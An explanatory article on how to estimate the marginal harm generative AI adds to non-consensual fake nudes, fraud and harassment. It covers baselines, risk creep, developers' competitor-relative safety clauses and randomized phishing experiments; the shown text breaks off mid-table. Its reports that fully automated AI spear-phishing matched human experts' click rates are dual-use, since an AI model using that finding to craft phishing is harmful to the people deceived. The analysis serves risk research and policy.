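# Measuring the Marginal Harm of Generative AI in Image Abuse, Fraud and Harassment

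## What marginal harm is and how it is calculated

The *marginal harm* of a tool is the harm that occurs with the tool available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Some people use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, to make fake nude pictures of people they know, to cheat strangers out of money, or to harass. None of these offences is new, so a count of the cases in which an offender used AI does not measure how much harm AI has added.

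The harm a generative AI tool adds depends on what its user would have done without it. Suppose one man spends an evening making a fake nude of a colleague in photo-editing software, and another gets much the same picture of a colleague from an app in a minute. Both colleagues suffer much the same wrong, but the app's user might otherwise have used the photo editor, given up, or never had the idea. Likewise, suppose one fraudster writes an email posing as a supplier chasing an unpaid invoice, and another has a language model, a program that generates text, write it. If each email costs its recipient $500, the losses are equal, whatever the language model contributed.

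### The older methods

Faked photographs are nearly as old as photography. Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008) dates the first manipulated pictures to the 1860s. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Boston photographer William Mumler began producing portraits in 1862 in which the dead seemed to appear beside the living. Editing software later let anyone with a home computer and some patience combine photographs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that people have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, and cites criminal charges in Tennessee in 2009.

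In the late 2010s, new software automated the work of putting one person's face on another's body in a video. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a report for the security company Sensity, cites the company's 2019 finding that 96% of such "deepfake" videos online were pornographic and that the great majority showed celebrities. The software still required moderate programming skill and a graphics processor.

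Their report concerned an easier tool to use, a bot (an automated account) on the messaging service Telegram. It launched in July 2019, was free, and worked from a phone. By the end of July 2020 its users had publicly shared 104,852 sexualised images of women, up 198% in three months. Ajder and colleagues use the number of images as an estimate of the number of women targeted. This is rough, since one woman may appear in several images and the count excludes images that users kept to themselves. Rappler reported that Sensity later put the number targeted at possibly more than 680,000. When the bot's operators polled its users, 70% said they were after private individuals and 16% celebrities. Such bots have since multiplied. The OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gathers press reports from October 2024 of tools with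 millions of users.

Stable Diffusion, one of the first image generators available to the general public, came out in August 2022, three years after the bot. An analyst who compares today with 2021 is therefore comparing good automated tools with crude ones, and would need an earlier baseline to compare AI with work by hand.

In bulk phishing, an older method of fraud, an offender sends one deceptive message to a very large number of addresses, hoping that a few recipients will hand over a password or a payment. This can be profitable even when almost everybody ignores the message, because each extra copy costs almost nothing. By 2007, bulk phishing was common enough that Microsoft advertised a phishing filter in its web browser. Spear phishing, in which the offender uses information about one recipient to tailor a message to them, takes more labour per victim. So do scam call centres, which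 pay staff to persuade people over the telephone to hand over money. Before language models, fraudsters therefore usually couldn't personalise their approach to large numbers of people at low cost.

### The difference between two worlds

Write H₁ for the harm in the world where a tool is available, and H₀ for the harm in a world that is otherwise the same but lacks the tool. Marginal harm is

M = H₁ − H₀

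Surveys, complaints and court records provide evidence about H₁. Nobody can observe H₀, so researchers have to infer it from an earlier period, a place without the tool, an experiment or a model. The result depends on which baseline they choose. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), AI developers choose baselines inconsistently.

Either total becomes easier to handle once an analyst splits it into three factors:

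harm = attempts × success rate × severity

Severity here means the harm done per successful case. Risk managers commonly split harm into factors this way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often a harmful sequence of events begins by the probability that it runs to completion and by the damage that results. They also divide attempts into the number of offenders and the attempts each one makes in a year, which is useful because a tool may increase the number of offenders without increasing how often existing offenders act. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same calculation to cyberattacks. They calculate the product for each route an attacker might take, with and without AI, and add up the differences.

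Suppose a group of fraudsters sends 1,000 messages by hand, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500. With a language model, the group sends 3,000 messages, and 3% succeed.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per case | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1,000 | 2% | $500 | $10,000 |
| With the tool | 3,000 | 3% | $500 | $45,000 |

The marginal harm is $35,000. If the tool had raised only the number of messages, the loss would have been $30,000, or $20,000 more than before. If it had raised only the success rate, the loss would have been $15,000, or $5,000 more. The remaining $10,000 arises because the extra messages also succeed more often. An experimenter who showed volunteers both kinds of message would detect only the rise in success rate from 2% to 3%. Applied to the old volume of 1,000 messages, that result would account for one seventh of the added loss.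 A cost study that measured only the extra volume would also underestimate the added loss, though by less.

Anterola and colleagues calculate the success rate by treating an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and multiplying the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. A fraudulent email has to get past the filter, convince its reader, and lead to a payment that the bank lets through. If the probabilities are 50%, 8% and 50%, the success rate is 2%. A more convincing text that raises the middle figure to 12% gives the 3% in the example. If the email provider then improves its filter so that only a third of the messages arrive, the rate falls back to 2%, even though the text is just as persuasive. An improvement that a tool gives an offender at one stage, known as *uplift*, can therefore exist without any marginal harm.

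Severity is easiest to measure when the loss is financial. With a fake nude, "success" may mean only that the picture exists, which an app makes almost certain. Severity then depends almost entirely on who sees the picture, how long it circulates and what the person in it loses. Anterola and colleagues ask analysts to fix a unit of harm for each domain in advance. Combining fraud and image abuse into a single total would require putting a price on distress, so it is more honest to report them separately.

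The result should also be given as an amount, not just a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a tool that triples a very rare kind of fraud may do less damage than one that increases a common kind by a few per cent.

If the fraudsters instead use a language model to write all 1,000 messages, but 2% still succeed and each success still costs $500, the police could truthfully report that AI was involved in 100% of the cases and in the entire $10,000 of losses. But the marginal harm is zero, because AI only saved the offenders some writing. This is *displacement*, the replacement of an older method by AI in offences that would have happened anyway.

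A zero of this kind can still hide a change in who gets hurt. If offenders switched from targeting celebrities to targeting schoolmates while the total stayed the same, the schoolmates would have a real grievance against the tool, but M would not reflect the change unless the analyst calculated it separately for each group.

### From AI-involved harm to marginal harm

Most published figures describe cases that are *AI-involved*, meaning that somebody used AI or that an investigator believes so. Some are cruder still. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports a study by the organisation AI Forensics of nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels, in which the word "bot" occurs 16,232 times. Such a number is good evidence of demand. To get from AI-involved harm to harm that is *AI-attributable*, which would not have occurred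 had the tool been unavailable, takes two more quantities:

M = A(1 − d·r)

A is the total harm in AI-involved cases. The term d is the share of that harm from offences that would have happened without AI. Because d is a share of harm rather than of cases, a few very costly frauds may outweigh many small ones. The term r is the harm those same offences would have done by older methods, as a fraction of the harm they did with AI.

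Of the harm A from AI-involved offences, d·A comes from offences that would have happened anyway. Without the tool, those offences would have caused r times as much harm, or d·r·A. The other AI-involved offences would not have happened, so they would have caused no harm. The marginal harm is therefore A − d·r·A, or A(1 − d·r).

The example of the fraudsters' 3,000 messages provides a check on the formula. All of the messages used AI, so A is $45,000. The fraudsters would have sent a thousand of them anyway, and those caused $15,000 of the losses, so d is 1/3. Written by hand, the same thousand would have caused $10,000 in losses, so r is 2/3. The product of d and r is 2/9, so M is 7/9 of $45,000, or $35,000, as before. In the example where the model only saved typing, d and r are both 1, so M is zero.

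Some other values show how much the answer can move. Each cell gives the share of AI-involved harm that is marginal.

| Share that would have happened anyway (d) | Older methods half as harmful (r = 0.5) | Older methods 80% as harmful (r = 0.8) | Older methods equally harmful (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 28% | 10% |

In the bottom row, displacement is heavy and the old method works about as well as the new one, so a small error in d produces a large error in M. With r at 1, moving d from 90% to 95% cuts the estimate in half. The same error hardly matters where most offenders are newcomers. The value of r can also exceed 1. This would happen if people took more care over hand-made fakes and these fooled more people than the app's output does, and M would then be negative if d were high enough.

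The formula assumes that AI leaves all other cases unchanged, but it may not. People who have read about AI fraud may grow suspicious of every unexpected email, including those written by a person, which would reduce fraud committed without AI. AI can also increase the harm in cases where nobody used it. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, who warned that people caught with real material could claim it was synthetic, and that moderators would have to sift through lifelike fakes to find the children in real danger. An analyst who suspects such spillovers should add a term equal to the current harm in cases without AI minus what that harm would have been if the tool had never existed.

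Forecasts often simplify further by assuming that every offender makes full use of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), whose scenarios include phishing by low-skilled criminals, defines marginal risk as the risk added under that assumption. This is a reasonable way to estimate how bad things could get, but a poor guide to last year's losses, because only some offenders used AI.

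### Six steps, and altered images as the example

Neither formula is much use without inputs, and Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to check whether an analysis has them. They wrote it for *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, so the developer can neither monitor use nor withdraw the model. They use the term marginal risk, which covers harm that may still happen as well as harm already done. The procedure has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They test it on two examples, one of which is sexual images altered without the subject's consent.

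The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would do what and with what resources. For altered images, the offenders are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know and public figures. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues list Photoshop, face-swapping and the Telegram bot of 2020, along with the extortion and psychological damage that such images already caused. The third step is to assess existing defences. These did little to stop people making the images, because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. They were somewhat better at limiting distribution, since social media platforms could remove images and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinated takedowns.

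The analyst then examines the evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues report that people had used open-weight models over the preceding two years to create "vast amounts" of altered intimate images. Users could adapt the models to depict a specific person, and non-experts found them much easier to use than Photoshop. Safeguards that a closed model's developer could enforce were easy to remove from an open one. In the attribution formula, the volume of images bears on A. The ease of use suggests that d is low, since many of the new offenders could not or would not have made the images by hand, and better likenesses suggest that r is low. The paper does not quantify any of the three. I think its conclusion that the marginal risk is considerable is persuasive on any reading of the evidence, but it tells us the direction of the effect, not its size.

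The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on a laptop or a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues think it infeasible to stop them from spreading. They see more promise in acting against models tailored for abuse and against distribution of the images, but they doubt how well new laws would work on anonymous or encrypted channels. Later evidence gives this doubt some support. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis traces referral networks, backup websites and payment routes that can keep the trade going after one bot disappears. The last step is to state uncertainties and assumptions. For altered images, the main assumption is that models already in circulation will remain in use, however good the safeguards on future models become.

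By contrast, they judged the marginal risk low in their other example, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could cite tests in which AI agents made progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

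### How seven earlier studies fared

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade earlier work. They picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and asked whether it addressed each step fully, in part or not at all.

| Subject of the study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | full | part | none | none | part | none |
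| Cyberattacks | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | part | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
| Non-consensual intimate images | full | part | none | part | part | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

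Six of the seven were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk in the graders' sense. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing gave examples of successful scams, but did not estimate how much damage spear phishing was already doing or examine whether messages from a language model would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Lakatos's 2023 report on sites that undress people in photographs documented tens of millions of visitors and linked the growth to open-weight models. It included no comparison with Photoshop or with closed models, so it gave no basis for estimating d or r.

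The study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues was the only one to address every step. It started from a measurement showing that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums the researchers examined. It also described the existing legal and technical defences and how open-weight models weakened them. A study could receive full marks for addressing every step without calculating the added harm.

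Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, since several of these authors had set out to answer other questions. The grades apply to individual studies from 2019 to 2023, not to whole fields, and do not cover later research. The six questions are now more useful than the grades, though Ziosi and colleagues still described the framework as an initial one in April 2026.

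### Why frequent harms are easier to measure

Much of the literature on marginal risk concerns catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, which have to be estimated before they happen. Fraud and image abuse happen every day, so researchers can study cases that have already occurred.

Changes in common harms are easier to detect than changes in rare ones, partly because large counts vary proportionally less by chance. If cases occur independently, a yearly count of 10,000 will vary by about 100 (the square root of the count), or 1%, so a 10% rise would stand out clearly. Counts vary more when cases cluster, as when one offender has many victims. If a disaster strikes on average once in a hundred years, about 90% of decades will pass without one. If a new technology doubles the risk, about 82% still will, so a quiet decade provides almost no evidence about whether the risk has doubled.

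Engineers have long faced this problem. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years. Analysts can't verify such a low rate by waiting for failures, so they break the disaster into steps and estimate each one, using expert judgement where data are lacking. Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of recent biological weapons attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk of one. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons but concluded that the evidence was too limited.

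When a harm is frequent, researchers can survey victims, track monthly complaints, compare places with and without access to a tool, and run experiments to test whether people fall for a message. They can also find out when their predictions are wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses don't rise that much, its makers know they must re-examine the model.

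More data does not correct every error, however. For their baseline of worldwide cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, based on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and spending on security. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, from 859,532 complaints. The two totals differ about thirtyfold, partly because they cover different territory and count different costs, and partly because many victims never report. More complaints would reduce the random error in the FBI's figure but would not correct for under-reporting. They would not reveal d or r either, because victims seldom know whether AI was involved and cannot know what the offender would have done without it.

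## Which baseline to measure from

The difference H₁ − H₀ is undefined until the analyst decides what the world without the tool contains. That world may have no generative AI at all, or it may lack only one model while all the others remain available.

Suppose a company plans to publish a new image-editing model as an open-weight download. After the release, people in one country will make fake sexual images of 10,400 others a year. (The figures in this example are imaginary.) An analyst could compare that outcome with any of five baselines. A *pre-AI baseline* includes only the methods that existed before modern generative models, such as manual photo editing. A fixed-date baseline includes the tools of some past year, here 2023. A third baseline treats the company's own previous model as the best available and ignores rivals' models. A *post-AI baseline* includes every generative model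 already available, including competitors' models. The fifth baseline is a restricted release of the same model, which would run only on the company's servers and refuse to sexualise photographs.

| Baseline world | People targeted per year | Added by the open release |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods only | 2,000 | 8,400 |
| Tools of 2023 | 6,000 | 4,400 |
| The company's previous model, without rivals | 8,500 | 1,900 |
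| Everything already available | 10,000 | 400 |
| The same model, hosted and restricted | 10,050 | 350 |

Generative AI as a whole has added 8,400, of which 8,000 was there before the company published anything. The release itself adds 400. The 350 is the difference between publishing the weights and hosting the model, and it is the figure the company needs if it is going to release the model in some form anyway.

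Comparing a new model with its predecessor is practical because the developer can test both itself. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude with its predecessor in 2024. But the result depends on how good the previous model was. A developer that started late and had a poor earlier model would report a large increase even if its new model only matched its rivals' models.

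A baseline fixed to a date can also hide harm if the date is too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines one threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, give 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline. A 2023 baseline may suit weapons research, but it doesn't work for image abuse. The Telegram bot and Stable Diffusion were both in use by then, so much of the harm would be included in the baseline. In the table, starting from 2023 removes 4,000 people from the count.

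The analyst also cannot use the number of cases from the chosen year as the baseline. The baseline is today's world, with its phones, laws and willingness to report, but with the older tools. Murray and colleagues build their no-AI estimates from historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' judgement, and this evidence becomes more outdated every year.

### How small additions accumulate

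Companies that use a post-AI baseline can each act reasonably and still produce a bad result together. Spelled out, the argument that Alaga and Chen make has four premises:

1. Developers approve a release if the harm it adds stays below some limit.
2. They measure the addition from a baseline that includes the models already available.
3. Each model, once released, becomes part of the baseline for the next.
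4. Nobody applies a limit to the total.

Each release in a long series can therefore pass while the total rises to a level nobody would have approved at the start. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

Suppose the limit is 5% and each release adds 4% to whatever harm it finds. Ten releases multiply the harm by 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48. Starting from 10,000 people targeted a year:

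| Release | People targeted per year | Rise over the previous total | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,400 | 4% | 4% |
| 2nd | 10,816 | 4% | 8% |
| 5th | 12,167 | 4% | 22% |
| 10th | 14,802 | 4% | 48% |

If the companies had measured from the starting point, the second release would have failed. Ten releases raise the harm by 48% rather than 40% because each 4% increase applies to a larger total. The tenth release adds 569 people, compared with 400 for the first. Setting the limit as a number of people rather than a percentage would help a little. A limit of 500, which is 5% of the original total, would stop the seventh release, but the first six would already have raised the harm by 27%.

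*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. In its example, risk grows exponentially because the percentage increase stays constant. The growth of actual image abuse would slow at some point, since a finite number of people are willing to commit it. The paper makes a stronger argument about open-weight models. Their developers can't withdraw them, so each open release permanently raises the baseline.

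The argument also holds only if every release adds some harm, and a model that just matches its rivals might add almost none. But small increases are hard to distinguish from zero. Suppose half of the volunteers in an experiment succeed at a task with the old tools and 52% succeed with the new one, a 4% relative improvement. The experimenters would need nearly 10,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A developer that tests a few hundred people could honestly report "no significant uplift" for ten releases in a row while the harm rose by about half.

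### The case for counting only what a release adds

Restricting a tool does little good if offenders can easily switch to an equal one. Suppose that offenders use the company's new model on 4,000 of the 10,400 people targeted, and that without it, 3,600 of the 4,000 would have suffered the same thing through a competitor's product. In the attribution formula, A is 4,000, d is 0.9 and r is 1, which gives the same marginal harm of 400. Keeping the model off the market would spare 400 of the 4,000 people, but it would also take a useful photo editor away from legitimate users.

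*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open releases, arguing that a model adds minimal net risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It therefore recommends stricter testing as a model approaches or passes the best closed ones. It also acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so developers who say their model adds nothing new often haven't checked.

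A pre-AI baseline is also a flawed guide to one company's decision. Measuring from it attributes 8,400 victims to the company, although 8,000 of them were victims of tools that others had released. If ten companies each accepted responsibility for 8,000 victims, the total would be 80,000, but only about 10,000 people in the country are targeted each year.

Measuring from the pre-AI baseline also hides improvements. A model's safeguards might be so good that it draws customers away from laxer products and reduces the number of people targeted from 10,000 to 9,900. The release then prevents 100 cases relative to the post-AI baseline, but the total is still 7,900 above the pre-AI baseline. A regulator who looked only at the 7,900 increase might ban a product that was doing some good.

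Companies also make a strategic argument. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which a careful developer pauses, others carry on, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a fixed standard could handicap developers whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This argument is plausible, but companies also have an interest in believing it.

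### When a competitor's model sets the standard

Some companies have written the argument into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The policies cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so these clauses don't apply to fake nudes, but the same reasoning could be used there.

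OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has one of the most detailed clauses on responding to other developers' releases. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026 OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

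Meta's policy of February 2025 went further by counting a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would put neither of two equally dangerous models at the threshold, because the catastrophe could still occur with the other one.

To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would barely change the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model definitely required them. A developer that has trouble assessing its own model will have more trouble assessing a competitor's, whose safeguards may be partly secret.

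The last judgement, about total risk, holds only if offenders know that the laxer model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Image abuse gives some reason to agree. A teenager may have a famous company's app on his phone and never have heard of an obscure rival. Installing an open-weight model takes some effort, even if the model is free, and a person acting on impulse may not bother. An extortionist could use one model for the picture and another for the threats.

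Measuring companies against one another also gives them an incentive to weaken their safeguards, because the least careful company sets the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's limits how far it can weaken them, but if the other developer's safeguards keep getting weaker, OpenAI could keep weakening its own without breaking that promise.

### Does marginal risk excuse everyone?

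The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the concept of "marginal risk" itself. He is concerned with AI systems that might kill millions of people, and he thinks that institutions that adopt the concept make unacceptable risks look reasonable. He compares an AI developer to a laboratory so careless with dangerous viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would be no more acceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. Krueger allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk. He argues that developers should agree not to build such systems, and that a norm of marginal thinking works against such an agreement.

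He also points out that a developer can easily evade a marginal limit by taking smaller steps. In the earlier example, a model that added 8% would break the 5% limit, but the same improvement would pass if split into two releases of 4% each. If ten companies each add 1% in the same month, the total grows by about 10%, though each company's share looks trivial.

One reader replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, because the people building it believe they are improving the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the concept and its use in policy, regardless of individuals' motives. Given the clauses described above, he seems right that companies use the concept.

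In a more damaging reply, the reader challenged Krueger's arithmetic. Krueger had suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reader imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, with a 90% chance that whichever AI comes first is deadly. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third therefore adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple and noted that it works better when the risks are small. The reader agreed that such calculations leave out the possibility of coordination.

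The exchange also shows a weakness in the laboratory comparison. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, their combined chance is 1.99%. The second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one, so someone using marginal analysis would still condemn it. The risks from separate laboratories add up, whereas image tools can substitute for one another. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest where several developers each make the same harm possible and none of them is needed for it.

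### Ten equivalent tools

Suppose offenders use ten equally good tools, all hosted by their makers, to target 10,000 people each year. If any one tool closes, its users move to the other nine and the number of people targeted stays at 10,000. If all ten close, offenders go back to older methods and the number falls to 2,000.

Each tool's marginal harm is zero when measured against a world with the other nine, yet the ten tools together add 8,000 victims a year. The post-AI figure correctly predicts what closing one tool would achieve. But it is an absurd basis for judging the tools, because it implies that no company is responsible for a harm that exists only because of their tools.

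The pre-AI baseline counts all 8,000 victims but attributes all of them to each company. A regulator who closed one tool on the strength of that number would expect 8,000 fewer victims, but the total would not change. Dividing the harm by order of arrival is no better, because it assigns all 8,000 victims to the first tool and none to the nine identical products that followed. The Shapley value, a fairer rule from game theory, averages each tool's contribution over every possible order of arrival, which gives 800 per tool here. That might be a sensible way to share out compensation, but it still doesn't predict what happens when one tool closes.

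Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts nevertheless hold every mine liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. They suggest that AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to intimate images of the same person, even if no single model added marginal harm.

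A forecast should use a baseline that matches what the decision-maker can change. If the ten tools really are equivalent, a company that controls one should expect to prevent nothing by withdrawing it. A government that can act against all ten should compare the present with a world without them, and expect 8,000 fewer victims. If the government can reach only nine, their users will move to the tenth and the effort will fail.

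For the same reason, a marginal harm of zero can change even if the tool doesn't. Suppose an eleventh company now publishes an equivalent open-weight model, which adds no victims today, and there is a one in five chance that the government will later close all ten hosted tools. If that happened, there would be 10,000 victims a year with the open model available, instead of 2,000 without it. The release's expected marginal harm is therefore a fifth of 8,000, or 1,600 victims a year after the closure date, which a company omits if it reports only today's figure.

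### Reporting two baselines

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Developers could also report results from both baselines. In the earlier series of releases, the tenth company would state that its model adds 4% to present harm and brings the total to 48% above its level before the first release. Readers would then see that the 4% is only part of the increase, and would notice if a developer switched baselines between reports.

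Anthropic already does something like this for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the company's periodic Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. Where marginal risk plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, as well as from the chief executive.

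Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite removed an implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. They think the older policy's escape clause about competitors would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it was not. They prefer the new policy's open admission, but note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

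Reporting two numbers doesn't establish how much total harm is too much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. If there is no threshold, a company can report the 48% faithfully every year without being required to act on it.

The pre-AI figure will also become harder to estimate. An eighteen-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate in 2026 was about fourteen when Stable Diffusion appeared, and may never have edited a photograph by hand. Researchers can measure how well older methods work, but few recent offenders have used only those methods.

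Even with perfect estimates and an agreed limit, someone would have to act on them. If the tenth company withheld its model, the number of people targeted would fall from 14,802 to 14,233. The number would return to 10,000 only if the other nine companies also withheld theirs, and any company that had already published open weights could no longer withdraw them.

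## Quality: does AI-made material deceive better than hand-made material?

Whichever baseline an analyst chooses, someone has to measure how well its older methods work. The quality of a message or recording mainly affects the success rate, the second of the three factors in the harm calculation. Researchers can measure this rate without waiting for crimes to happen by showing AI-made material to some people and hand-made material to others, then counting how many in each group are deceived.

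In a controlled experiment of this kind, researchers assign people to groups at random. If they sent the AI-written emails to new recruits and the hand-written ones to the security department, the AI would look more persuasive than it is. Random assignment spreads trusting and cautious people roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the emails. The researchers also need an outcome they can count, usually clicks on a link in phishing experiments.

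Most of the disagreement about AI phishing comes from the choice of which emails to compare, which random assignment doesn't settle. Suppose an AI writes emails that mention each recipient's own work, while the control group gets a crude mass mailing. The emails then differ both in who wrote them and in whether they use personal details, which a criminal could have looked up by hand. To separate the two effects, a study needs four groups, one for each combination of generic or personalised email and human or AI author.

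*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that participants rated emails from language models as less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. That collection contains only emails that somebody recognised as phishing, so it probably lacks the best human work, and the comparison may make the models look better than they are. The participants were also asked to judge the emails, so they likely read them more carefully than someone clearing an inbox would.

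### AI against spam, and AI against an expert

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email on 101 volunteers recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each result.

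| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated AI | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

The AI emails drew more than four times as many clicks as ordinary spam, but the expert email, which involved no AI, drew just as many. The whole rise from 12% to 54% therefore occurs without AI, and comes from some mixture of skilled writing and a better fit to the reader. Among people who explained their decision, about 40% in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the generic group.

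Only the comparison of 54% with 54% tests AI against skilled people, and it shows no advantage for either. The test wasn't perfectly fair, though, because the experts sent their whole group the same email, about a research project that would appeal to almost anyone at a university. The AI wrote a separate email for each person from a profile it had compiled. An expert who had researched every recipient might have done better.

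A formatting mistake may have biased the comparison in the other direction. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past its intended end and made a large block of the text clickable. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). If the mistake raised the number of clicks, correctly formatted expert emails would have done worse than the AI's. Heiding and colleagues point out that a gap this size among so few people may be noise.

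The tie between the AI and the expert is also uncertain, because each group had only about 25 people. The result is compatible with the AI being anywhere from about 25 percentage points worse than the expert to about 25 points better. The study was designed to detect large effects, such as the gap between 12% and 54%. It would have needed about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 54% from 64%.

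### Four kinds of email, 7,741 employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested all four combinations in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They ran their experiment within the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university, whose employees could not opt out. A week after a general warning, employees began to receive one of four kinds of email.

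| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
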